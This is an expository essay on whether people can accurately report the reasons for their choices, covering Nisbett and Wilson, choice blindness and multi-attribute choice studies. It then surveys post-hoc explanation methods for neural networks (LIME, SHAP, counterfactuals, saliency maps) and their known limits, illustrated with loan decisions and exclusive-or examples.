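The accuracy of someone's report about her reasons does not prove whether she has access to them. A shopper who gave a wrong reason might have realised that an item's position had swayed her and kept quiet to avoid looking foolish, a possibility Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. A driver who says she stopped because the light was changing is surely right, but a stranger would have given the same explanation.

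Nisbett and Wilson therefore compared people's reports with the guesses of observers who had only a description of the situation. They proposed that a report should count as awareness only if it "exceeds in accuracy that obtained from observers". Most of their argument depends on this comparison, the observer control. For instance, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present, and that they persistently deny that the bystanders influenced them. When Latané and Darley described the experiments to other people, these observers also said that bystanders would make no difference.

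The fullest test was an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied five things: whether the file described her as attractive, whether it gave her superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader judged how much she liked the applicant and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed, then said how the factors had affected each judgement. The experimenters worked out the true effects by comparing readers whose files included a detail with those whose files did not. The observers saw no file and answered general questions, such as how much more they would like someone who was attractive.

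The table gives the correlations, where 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Judgement | Readers' reports with true effects | Readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Readers and observers both identified accurately what had affected the readers' judgements of intelligence, and the observers' guesses correlated 0.98 with the true effects. On the other three judgements, the readers' reports were nearly worthless, and the observers made much the same mistakes. The correlations are less reliable than they look because each compares only five pairs of averages, one for each factor. Still, it would be odd for the two groups to make such similar mistakes if the readers were looking inward and the observers were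 guessing.

Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that both groups consulted their beliefs about what usually causes what, many of which come from a shared culture. Most people see good grades as a sign of intelligence. Few would expect to like an applicant more because they were about to meet her, although earlier research had found this effect. Nisbett and Wilson also imagine a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may have asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that his six worst enemies had not been at this one. An observer could have asked the same question but could not have made that check.

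On this theory, people identify a cause correctly when it is noticeable and plausible and has few plausible rivals. They tend to miss the order or position of the options, tone of voice, things that didn't happen, and small causes of large effects. Insomniacs, for example, blamed stress or chronic anxiety and overlooked an overheated room. The theory also explains why people's reports about causes feel like introspection. People do have private knowledge of their feelings and attention, and they can easily confuse it with knowledge of what caused them.

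The observer control supports some of these conclusions better than others. When subjects and observers make the same mistakes, this suggests that their answers have the same source. But when both groups are right, the readers may have remembered what the observers had to work out, and equal accuracy does not show whether the readers did. John Adair and Barry Spinner similarly objected in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) that using the similarity between subjects and observers as evidence against access makes the test confounded. The stocking study, which is famous for the shoppers' denials, provides even weaker support because Nisbett and Wilson report no observer comparison for it.

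### The problem with averages

In 1978, Smith and Miller argued that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their position in a way that nothing could refute, had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and had used inappropriate statistical tests. *In Search of Introspection* (MacCoun, 1983) explains the first criticism by saying that Nisbett and Wilson treated accurate reports as lucky applications of a general belief and inaccurate ones as proof that people lacked access, so every report supported their position. The observer control partly answers this criticism, since reports that were consistently more accurate than observers' guesses would have counted against their position.

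The statistical complaint is more serious. Nisbett and Bellows compared average reports with average effects, which can hide what individuals know. Suppose ten people read that the applicant spilled her coffee. Five like her more for it, five like her less by the same amount, and all ten describe their own reaction correctly. The average effect and the average report are both zero. An observer who guesses "no effect" matches the average but is wrong about all ten people.

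The word-pair study has a related problem. If the pairs raised the frequency of a target answer from 10% to 20%, about half of the students who gave it would presumably have given it anyway. A student who said "Tide" because her mother used it may have been right about her reason, and no one can tell from the data which students were wrong. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people in their studies may often have been right to name some other influence as more important.

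Smith and Miller used the data from the job applicant experiment to compare each reader's ratings with her own reports. According to MacCoun, they found small but statistically significant correlations, so readers who said a factor had influenced them tended to give above-average ratings on that item. This is evidence that people know something about what influences their own judgments, but it does not suggest that they know much.

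A better design has each person make many judgements, so that researchers can calculate what influenced that particular person. Nisbett and Lee Ross objected in 1980 that people could then infer the influences by watching their own answers change. The objection is fair, but researchers can address it by comparing these people with observers who see the same answers and can make the same inference.

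MacCoun describes conflicting results from these newer studies. Peter White had people judge 32 fictitious characters and found that, on three of the five traits, those who reported their reasons immediately were more accurate than those who reported them a week later. When he averaged across people, as Nisbett and his colleagues had, the difference disappeared. Wright and Rip had 140 high-school students and their parents rank 32 imaginary colleges, then say what had mattered to themselves and to the other two members of the family. People were significantly more accurate about themselves than their relatives were, even though the relatives had done the same task and known them for years.

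Weiss and Brown got the opposite result. Women recorded their mood every day for two months, along with things that might affect it, such as the weather and the day of the week. At the end, their beliefs about what had affected their mood differed greatly from the statistical estimates and were almost identical to observers' guesses. Wilson and two colleagues found the same thing in 1982.

The results may differ because the two tasks call for different knowledge. Someone who ranks colleges can notice which of the listed features she keeps coming back to. To know how weekdays affect her mood, she would have to keep a tally over some sixty days, and she can't do that in her head any better than an observer can. If so, both sets of results could be right.

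Researchers did not pursue the question for long. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) found 2,633 citations of Nisbett and Wilson's paper but no research programme that continued its work. They attribute this to how hard it is to separate all the influences on a report when subjects are compared with observers. By the late 1980s White himself thought further refinement would probably be "an empty methodological exercise".

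### Remembering a thought and explaining a choice

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, offered a way to tell good reports from bad ones. In their model, what a person is attending to is in her short-term memory, and she can report it while it is there. Some of it passes into long-term memory, and she may be able to retrieve it later if asked the right question. If she never attended to something, she cannot remember it, so she has to infer it when someone asks. This model resembles the idea in the remark about opening up programs, which Simon co-wrote with Newell.

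This suggests a different reading of Maier's experiment. Ericsson and Simon point to a less often cited result, that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step also reported the hint. The people who did not mention the hint had reached the solution in a single step. The sight of the moving cord may have led them to the answer so quickly that it was gone from short-term memory before anyone asked. They would then have forgotten the hint within a minute or so, which is a more modest conclusion than that people cannot observe their own thinking.

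Ericsson and Simon had three main criticisms of the studies in Nisbett and Wilson's review. Many of the questions, such as "Why do you suppose you did?", invited speculation, and people could answer them without consulting their memory. In many of the studies, the researchers also waited too long before asking. Finally, some questions asked for information that had never been in anyone's memory. For example, a student who hears a power saw during a film has never watched that film without the noise, so she can only guess how she would have rated it otherwise.

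They also cited experiments in which people's statements agreed closely with their behaviour. In a card-sorting study by Dulany and O'Connell, people stated a rule on each trial and then placed the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. In another study, people gave reasons for where they had put a card, and the reasons fitted the placement on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. The second result is weaker evidence because an observer who saw the placement could also have come up with a reason that fitted it. The first is stronger because people stated the rule before they acted, although sorting cards by a rule is a highly deliberate task.

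The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know some private facts, such as the focus of their attention and the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon note that these are the same facts their own model says people can report. Both papers also imply that people fill gaps by inference. It is therefore better to ask people what they were thinking about than why they did something, because answering the second question often requires a causal analysis that nobody carried out at the time. Practice should also make reasons harder to report, since people stop attending to steps that have become automatic. This fits Clancey's guess that his physicians were skipping steps they no longer needed.

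*Telling Just What We Know*, published in *Philosophy* in December 2025, defends introspection. It returns to the stocking experiment and argues that sceptics have made two mistakes. The first is to treat the psychological causes of a decision process as the target of introspection, when the target should be the process itself. The second is to equate introspection with reasoning about the decision or looking back on it.

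The argument about targets is quite persuasive for a single shopper. She may have picked up the last pair, thought the weave felt finer, and chosen it for that reason. She was wrong about the weave, as Othello was wrong about Desdemona, but she could still be right that this thought moved her. The pair's position would then explain why she had the thought, but it would not be her reason, as with the smell of bread for Sandis's shopper. Nisbett and Wilson's data cannot rule this out, because they recorded which pair she chose and what she said, but not what she thought as she compared them.

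Even if this defence is right, people have access to less than the black-box objection requires. Suppose a loan officer reads applications more harshly late in the day and sincerely reports that an applicant's debts looked worrying. Her introspection may be perfect, but the applicant would still want to know that the officer would probably have approved the loan in the morning.

### Choice blindness

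Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals giving false reasons. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces each and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On three trials per person, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

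Out of 354 swaps, people noticed 46 (13%) at the time. Even when they had unlimited time to choose and the faces looked quite different, they noticed no more than 27% immediately. Counting people who said in a later interview that something had seemed wrong, the overall figure was at most 26%. People with unlimited time noticed more often than people with two or five seconds, but the similarity of the faces made no difference. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest, a psychology news service, that the interviews had ruled out people noticing but being afraid to say so.

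Most people explained a choice they had not made. Some of their explanations cannot have been true, as when someone who had chosen a blonde woman said he had preferred her for her dark hair. This is confabulation, a sincere account of one's reasons that does not match what produced the behaviour. Other people gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally chosen, such as praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were shown, so some trace of the real choice had survived the swap. A 2021 study by Rebouillat and colleagues likewise found that people's reports after such swaps combine internal evidence about the choice with the feedback they receive about it.

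Independent raters who did not know which reports were which found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between reports on real choices and reports on swapped ones. In 2006, Johansson and colleagues made a closer comparison, using 391 usable reports from 80 new participants. They counted many kinds of words and used latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that compares texts by their patterns of word use, and found very few differences. McLaughlin and Somerville later applied the method to investments and pensions instead of faces in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*.

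Johansson and colleagues mention a "radical reading" of their results, in which confabulation is the norm and truthful reporting "needs to be argued for". The experiment does not establish this, because the experimenter gave people false evidence about what they had chosen, and people rarely have reason to doubt such evidence. If a bank's files wrongly recorded that an officer had refused a loan, she might well explain the refusal, but that would not show that her explanations of her actual refusals are false. The similarity between true and false reports is also unsurprising, since people tend to mention eyes, hair and smiles whichever face they see.

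The experiment does rule out judging an explanation by how it sounds. A listener who relied on fluency, detail or confidence would have accepted explanations of swapped choices as readily as explanations of real ones. People's sincere explanations, like the bank employee's letter, can be plausible without being faithful.

### A hundred choices, nine attributes

The most thorough recent test found that people know their own reasons much better than earlier experiments suggested. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) revived the observer control and used a task that let them estimate each person's reasons from her choices. Participants came from American samples representative for age, race and gender. They made 100 choices between two options, each described by nine attributes. In two studies the options were imaginary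 homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third they were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it afterwards.

The standard model of such choices gives every option a value,

value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉,

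where each x is the option's score on one attribute and each w is the weight that the person gives that attribute. The person tends to choose the option with the higher value. People often simplify this calculation. They may consider only one attribute, give equal weight to every attribute they care about, or note only which option is better on an attribute and ignore by how much. Combining three ways of weighting with two ways of scoring gives six possible methods.

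An invented example with two attributes shows how the method can matter. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.5 for size and 0.8 for its kitchen. The person weights size at 0.75 and the kitchen at 0.20.

| Method | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full calculation | 0.715 | 0.535 | A |
| Equal weights | 1.1 | 1.3 | B |
| Size only | 0.9 | 0.5 | A |
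| Own weights, better or worse only | 0.75 | 0.20 | A |

Three of these four methods lead to the same choice, so a single choice reveals little about how someone made it. Over 100 varied choices, the methods produce different patterns of choices, so Morris and colleagues could estimate which method and weights best fitted each person. They checked the procedure on simulated choosers whose weights and methods they knew. They then compared the estimates with what people said. Participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute and how well a description of each shortcut matched what they had done.

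Morris and colleagues recruited another 300 people as observers for each of two studies and paired each observer with one of the original participants, or "deciders". The observer saw all of the decider's choices and earned a bonus for describing the decider's weights and method accurately. The deciders had no such bonus. These observers were much better informed than Nisbett and Wilson's, who had worked from a brief description. Because they had the same behavioural record as the deciders, this was a proper test of privileged access, which is the ability to use information about oneself that an outsider with the same record cannot use.

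| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of stated and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Observers' average correlation | about 0.63 | no observers | about 0.32 |
| Deciders who named the fully correct method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Guessing would have produced the fully correct method one time in six. Deciders were 24 to 35% more likely than observers to get it right, a fairly modest advantage. Their advantage on weights was larger. For homes, their reports explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as observers' reports did, and for films, five times as much.

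Morris and colleagues also described the home-rental task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. On average, the scientists expected a correlation of 0.44 between stated and fitted weights. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Senior faculty were the furthest off, with an average prediction of 0.32. The group was right about the choice methods, though, predicting that 36% of participants would name the correct one. The pessimism many psychologists took from the 1977 paper was therefore wrong about weights, at least for this task.

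Participants who used only one attribute inflate the average correlations slightly, because anyone who chose every home by size alone could get a perfect correlation by saying so. About half of the participants in the home studies used only one attribute, compared with 15% in the film study, but excluding them lowers the averages only slightly, as the table shows. The correlations also remain fairly high when they cover only each person's three most important attributes, at 0.71 and 0.80 for homes and 0.42 for films, so people were not just reporting which attributes they had ignored.

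A more basic limit is that nobody observed the deciders' actual reasons. Morris and colleagues inferred them from choices, so they faced the same difficulty as someone who has only the outputs of the two exclusive-or networks. Their model also assumes that people kept the same weights and method throughout. They reply that any mismatch between the model and people's actual decisions adds noise, and so probably makes people look less accurate than they are. That is reasonable for weights, which affect choices fairly directly. It is less reassuring for the details of how people combined the weights, and Morris and colleagues doubt that people could report those details.

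An advantage over observers also need not come from watching one's own decision. A woman who has always hated noisy streets could report giving traffic a heavy weight without having noticed anything about her last 100 choices. Nisbett and Wilson had allowed for this kind of private knowledge, and proposed asking people for their weights before the task as well as after it. Morris and colleagues asked only afterwards. Some of their evidence counts against this explanation. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers who were demographically similar to their decider did no better than others. Morris and colleagues accept that this does not rule the explanation out, and suggest a more decisive test, which is to change people's weights with a subtle visual cue and see whether they can report the change.

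Which explanation is right may not matter much for the black-box objection. If a loan officer can say how heavily she weighs debt against income more accurately than an auditor with all her files can, her account is useful to an applicant, whether she observed the weighting or already knew it about herself. Researchers have since given language models a similar choice task.

### Which reasons people report well

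Someone could report their reasons very accurately in Morris and colleagues' experiment and very inaccurately in Nisbett and Wilson's. Morris and colleagues randomised the order in which the two homes appeared, so a participant who slightly favoured whichever home came second, without knowing it, could still have reported all nine weights correctly and been scored as highly accurate. The two sets of findings are about different influences, so both can be true of the same decision.

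People seem to report a reason well when they had it in mind as they chose. It helps if the options come with labelled attributes, if the person applies the same standard repeatedly, and if someone asks soon afterwards. Morris and colleagues' study, which used tables of attributes, met all of these conditions, and they warn that influences may be harder to notice when nobody lists them. Even in this setting, accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of their measures, including questionnaires on how insightful people considered themselves, predicted who would do well. A confident account of one's reasons is therefore weak evidence that it is right.

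People are bad at identifying influences that they did not attend to or would not think of as reasons, such as position, the presence of other people, or a word they learned ten minutes earlier. They are also bad at answering questions about what they would have done otherwise and at identifying patterns spread over weeks. Writers who defend opaque machines on the grounds that people are opaque too usually have this sort of evidence in mind. It is good evidence that people are partly opaque to themselves, but not that they are as opaque as a network whose weights nobody can interpret.

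People may find social decisions even harder to explain accurately. Morris and colleagues note that people may not want to know about their own biases, or may know and not say. A loan officer can probably report fairly well how she weighed income against debts, but she is likely to be a poor source on whether the applicant's accent or the file she read just before affected her. A rejected applicant often most wants to know about influences like these. To detect them, the bank would have to compare many of the officer's decisions, or give her matched applications that differ only in the suspected detail.

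## 2012 to 2026: Explanations computed from inputs and outputs

A bank can test a neural network with matched applications far more easily than it can test a loan officer. The officer may remember the first application or guess what the bank is looking for. A trained network normally gives the same output for the same input, and the bank can run thousands of altered applications through it in an afternoon. The best-known methods for explaining deep networks rely on this advantage.

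Demand for these explanations grew after 2012, when a deep network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Until then, people who disliked black boxes could often use a readable model and lose little accuracy, as with the pneumonia data, but no readable model came close to AlexNet at recognising photographs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, describe a tension between accuracy and interpretability, because the most accurate models for large datasets were often hard for even experts to interpret.

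Some researchers began to inspect the insides of these networks almost at once, according to Barez and colleagues. Others treated the network as a sealed box, as Ashby's engineer had to, and built post-hoc explanations, which are made after the output by a separate process from the one that produced it. Lundberg and Lee define such an explanation as "any interpretable approximation of the original model". By that definition, an explanation only has to resemble the network's outputs in a readable form, so it need not tell a rejected applicant why the network rejected her.

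### Fitting a simple model near one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It rests on the idea that a network may be too complicated to summarise as a whole but fairly simple in the neighbourhood of one input, much as a winding road is nearly straight over a few metres. LIME works as follows:

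1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies of the input, each with some randomly chosen parts removed.
3. Run the network on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is higher the more the copy resembles the original.
5. Fit a simple model to the recorded outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few parts, and present its coefficients as the explanation.

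In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]².

Here f is the network, z is an altered copy of the input, and z′ is a list of 1s and 0s showing which parts of the input remain. The weight π(z) measures how close the copy is to the input, so L is the simple model's error near the input. Ω(g) is a penalty for the simple model's complexity.

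The exclusive-or networks are a small test case. For the input (1, 1), if removing an input means setting it to 0 and the weights are those in the table, the best fit is g = 0.89 − 0.33x − 0.33y.

| Copy (x, y) | Weight | Network's output | Fitted model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.56 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.56 |
| (0, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.89 |

In LIME's explanation, each input lowers the output by 0.33. This correctly gives the direction of the output's change when one input changes, but is badly wrong when both change. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a faithful linear explanation may not exist when a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, and suggest reporting how well the linear model fits.

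"'Why Should I Trust You?': Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier" also tested LIME on readable models trained to use at most ten words to classify any review, so the right answer was known. On average, LIME found more than 90% of those words. This is good evidence about simple models, but it doesn't show that LIME does as well on deep networks, where nobody has a list of the right words.

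LIME chooses its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations, as *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) points out. Deleting words also produces broken sentences, unlike most of a language model's training text. *LIME-LLM* (2026) replaces the deletions with fluent rewrites. On three benchmarks, this raised LIME's main score for ranking words by between 34% and 135%, roughly to the level of a method that uses the network's internals. That method still tended to do better on a second measure, because a fluent rewrite often changes a whole phrase, which makes it harder to tell which word mattered.

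### Dividing the output among the inputs

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they are a way to share a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee applied them to models under the name SHAP, treating the features of an input as the players and the output as the payout. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. v(S) is the output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have "baseline" values, which stand for missing information. The formula amounts to switching features from baseline to actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in output when i is switched. An exact calculation for 20 features needs about a million combinations, so people usually estimate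 the scores.

Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and five other methods explain an output as a sum of scores, one per feature. Among such methods, only Shapley values have three properties they considered desirable. The scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. Missing features score zero. A feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features. LIME's usual weights do not guarantee all three properties, but Lundberg and Lee found other weights that make LIME's fitting procedure produce Shapley values.

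For exclusive-or at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline, there are only two orders to consider.

| Order of switching | Change due to x | Change due to y |
|---|---|---|
| x first, then y | 0 to 1: +1 | 1 to 0: −1 |
| y first, then x | 1 to 0: −1 | 0 to 1: +1 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0 | 0 |

Both inputs score 0, yet changing either one flips the output. They score 0 because the output is 0 at both (1, 1) and (0, 0), which leaves no difference to divide between them, and each input's positive and negative effects cancel. The scores also depend on the baseline. With (0, 1) as the baseline, x scores −1 and y scores 0. Averaging over all four inputs as baselines gives −0.25 to each.

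*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) collects cases in which the feature that settles the prediction scores 0 while irrelevant features get nonzero scores. Some of these cases involve models whose outputs change gradually, so the problem is not limited to all-or-nothing outputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defends the methods by arguing that such failures occur when people use a method to answer a question it was not designed for. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but people do use the methods this way. In one study of clinical trials, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. The exclusive-or example shows why values near zero don't justify that conclusion.

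The two exclusive-or networks get the same Shapley values for any given baseline, as they must with any method that uses only outputs. They also get the same LIME explanation if LIME uses the same altered copies and weights for both. These methods describe the function a network computes, but not how the network computes it.

### The smallest change that alters the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have led to a different decision. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 was refused a loan but would have been offered one with an income of £45,000. They acknowledge that such a statement describes how a decision depends on external facts and leaves out the system's internal logic.

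To find a counterfactual, a program searches for an altered input x′ that minimises

λ [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′).

The target output is y′, and d measures the distance between the original input x and the altered one. The program increases λ until the output is close enough to the target. This resembles training a network, except that the program adjusts the input instead of the weights.

For exclusive-or at (1, 1), the output would have been 1 if x had been 0, and also if y had been 0. These two counterfactuals are equally close, and both show a dependence on the inputs that the Shapley scores of 0 do not. Like the scores, the counterfactuals are the same for both networks.

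The result depends heavily on how the program measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from their previous grades, entrance exam score and race. They then searched for what would have to change for a student to get an average prediction. One Black student had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. With an unadjusted measure of distance, the search changed her race to white and raised her grade average to 5.3, which is outside the expected range. When they adjusted the measure for how much each variable normally varies, the search still changed her race, but it raised her grade average only to 3.4 and raised her exam score to 33.4.

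A counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the network's output depended on race. Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual that leaves race alone doesn't show that race was irrelevant. A bank could therefore give a rejected applicant a true counterfactual about her income without mentioning that her district had also counted against her. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which would help as long as the bank doesn't choose all of them.

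The smallest change to a photograph that alters a network's label for it is often barely visible. Wachter and colleagues note that such altered images seem to lie just outside the range of real photographs, so a search for counterfactuals has to find an input that is plausible as well as close to the original.

### Saliency maps and the randomisation check

For image networks, the most common explanation is a saliency map, which marks the pixels that supposedly mattered to the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline, often a black image, to the actual image. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image. Guided Backprop works backwards through the network's layers and discards negative values, which produces sharper maps.

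In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the maps before and after. Randomising all the weights destroys everything the network has learned, so a map that explains what it learned should change a great deal.

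When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's layers, gradient maps changed, as did those of GradCAM, a method based on a late layer of the network. Maps from Guided Backprop and from a combined method, Guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same however many layers were randomised. The signs of the Integrated Gradients scores changed almost immediately, but the outline of a bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had random weights. The maps from the failing methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training.

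In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the labels, though the labels had no relation to the images. Guided Backprop's map still marked most of the strokes of a handwritten digit as evidence for its label, so anyone judging by eye could have mistaken the map for a good explanation.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the results depend on the task. When a picture contains one object that determines the label and another that does not, Guided Backprop highlights the right object in a trained network and produces a visibly different map for a random network. The check still became a routine precaution, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to the maps from its own new network. But passing is weak evidence that a map is faithful, because a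 map that changed arbitrarily with the weights would also pass.

### Methods that contradict each other

When two methods explain the same output differently, someone has to decide which to believe. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee described a refused loan for which one method scored a past bankruptcy as a reason to refuse and another as a reason to approve.

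Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network that classified news stories, they took the 11 highest-scoring words from each method. Most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of these words. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but both scored large patches of the image. The correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, was 0.001.

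They also showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. At (1, 1) on exclusive-or, each input had a LIME weight of −0.33 and a Shapley value of 0, and both calculations were correct. But a user who sees two lists headed "importance" may assume they are competing answers to the same question.

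Agreement between explanation methods would not show that their explanations are correct either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train networks so that explanation methods agree about them more often, so agreement can depend on how a network was trained. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that methods satisfying the usual mathematical requirements tend to give similar scores. Two such methods may therefore agree because they share assumptions.

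### An impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues asked whether feature attribution scores can answer practical questions, such as whether a higher income would improve an applicant's chances. They proved that for a broad group of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, answers based on the scores cannot be guaranteed to be more accurate than a coin flip.

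The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. In a complete method, the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline. In a linear method, if the model is just a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem also needs two assumptions about the setting:

- The feature can vary around its actual value, and the baseline includes some values outside that neighbourhood. One training example outside it is enough.
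- The class of possible models is rich enough to include any behaviour the user wants to tell apart near the input, combined with many different behaviours further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Linear models don't, and for them the scores are reliable.

The proof is easiest to see with a single feature. Completeness then fixes the score as

φ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline.

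Suppose a network gives an applicant with an income of £30,000 a 0.6 chance of approval, and the average over earlier applicants is 0.4. Income then scores +0.2, the difference between the two. Another network could give the same score even if its output falls as income rises above £30,000 while the first network's output increases, because the outputs at distant incomes can be adjusted to make each network's average 0.4. The applicant therefore can't work out from the score whether earning more would help.

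Bilodeau and colleagues proved that specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity. For a user trying to detect networks in which a higher income hurts, sensitivity is the chance of detecting one, and specificity is the chance of correctly clearing a network in which it helps. A coin flip achieves 0.5 on both. Both are worst cases over all possible networks, so the scores may still work well on the networks people actually train.

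Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and using each method's scores to predict what would happen when they changed a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but every method was close to chance on individual pixels. The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which depends only on what the network does at the input itself.

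The proposed remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the network many times to find out. If an applicant wants to know how her income affects the output, someone can vary the income on her form and see how the output changes. The pneumonia team could have checked the effect of asthma in the same way. Using this method means giving up on a general-purpose list of important features, which is probably the right choice.

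SHAP's defenders have tried to repair it instead. *VARSHAP* (2025) attributes SHAP's flaws to its dependence on how the model behaves far from the input, and proposes scores based on how the output varies near that input.

### Correlated features and retrained models

A more recent theorem concerns features that carry much the same information. Income and the ratio of debt to income, for instance, usually rise and fall together in lending data, though in opposite directions. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such features can have all three of these properties:

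- It is faithful, so it reflects what the model uses.
- It is stable, so it stays the same when engineers retrain the model from a different random start.
- It is complete, so it ranks every feature and declares no ties.

The proof takes four lines. When two features are nearly interchangeable, good models differ in which one they rely on more. A stable ranking ranks the same one higher for every model, so it is wrong for some of them. A computer has checked the proof and several hundred supporting results.

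Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their example of a credit model retrained 20 times on the same data, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. They suggest averaging feature scores across at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where features are interchangeable.

This matters less for faithfulness than it may seem, because a faithful explanation should change if one retrained model relies on income and another on the debt ratio. Caraker and colleagues themselves say that SHAP computes each model's Shapley values correctly. The averaged scores could even mislead a rejected applicant, because the single model that refused her may have relied on only one of the two features. But the theorem does undermine any inference from one model's ranking to what matters in the world, or to whether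 the lender's next model will discriminate.

### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin argues that explaining black boxes is a mistake when the decisions are important, because the explanations must sometimes be wrong. If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, it would be equivalent to that model, and people could use the explanation instead. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, a tenth of the people who receive it get a false account.

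As stated, this applies to explanations that try to stand in for the whole model. A narrower statement can be simple and entirely true. For example, the bank can check "You would have been approved with £1,000 less debt" by running the network once, even though the statement does not reproduce the network. The bank can also easily find many of the cases in which a stand-in fails by checking whether it gives the same output as the network for a given applicant.

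Rudin's second argument, which is harder to answer, is that an explanation can match every output and still cite the wrong factors. The news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a program courts use to predict reoffending, by building a simple model of its scores. The model included race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, and Rudin says COMPAS may not depend on race beyond those correlations. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. If ProPublica had been able to run COMPAS, it could have tested whether race affected the scores by changing a defendant's race, though COMPAS may not have taken race as an input.

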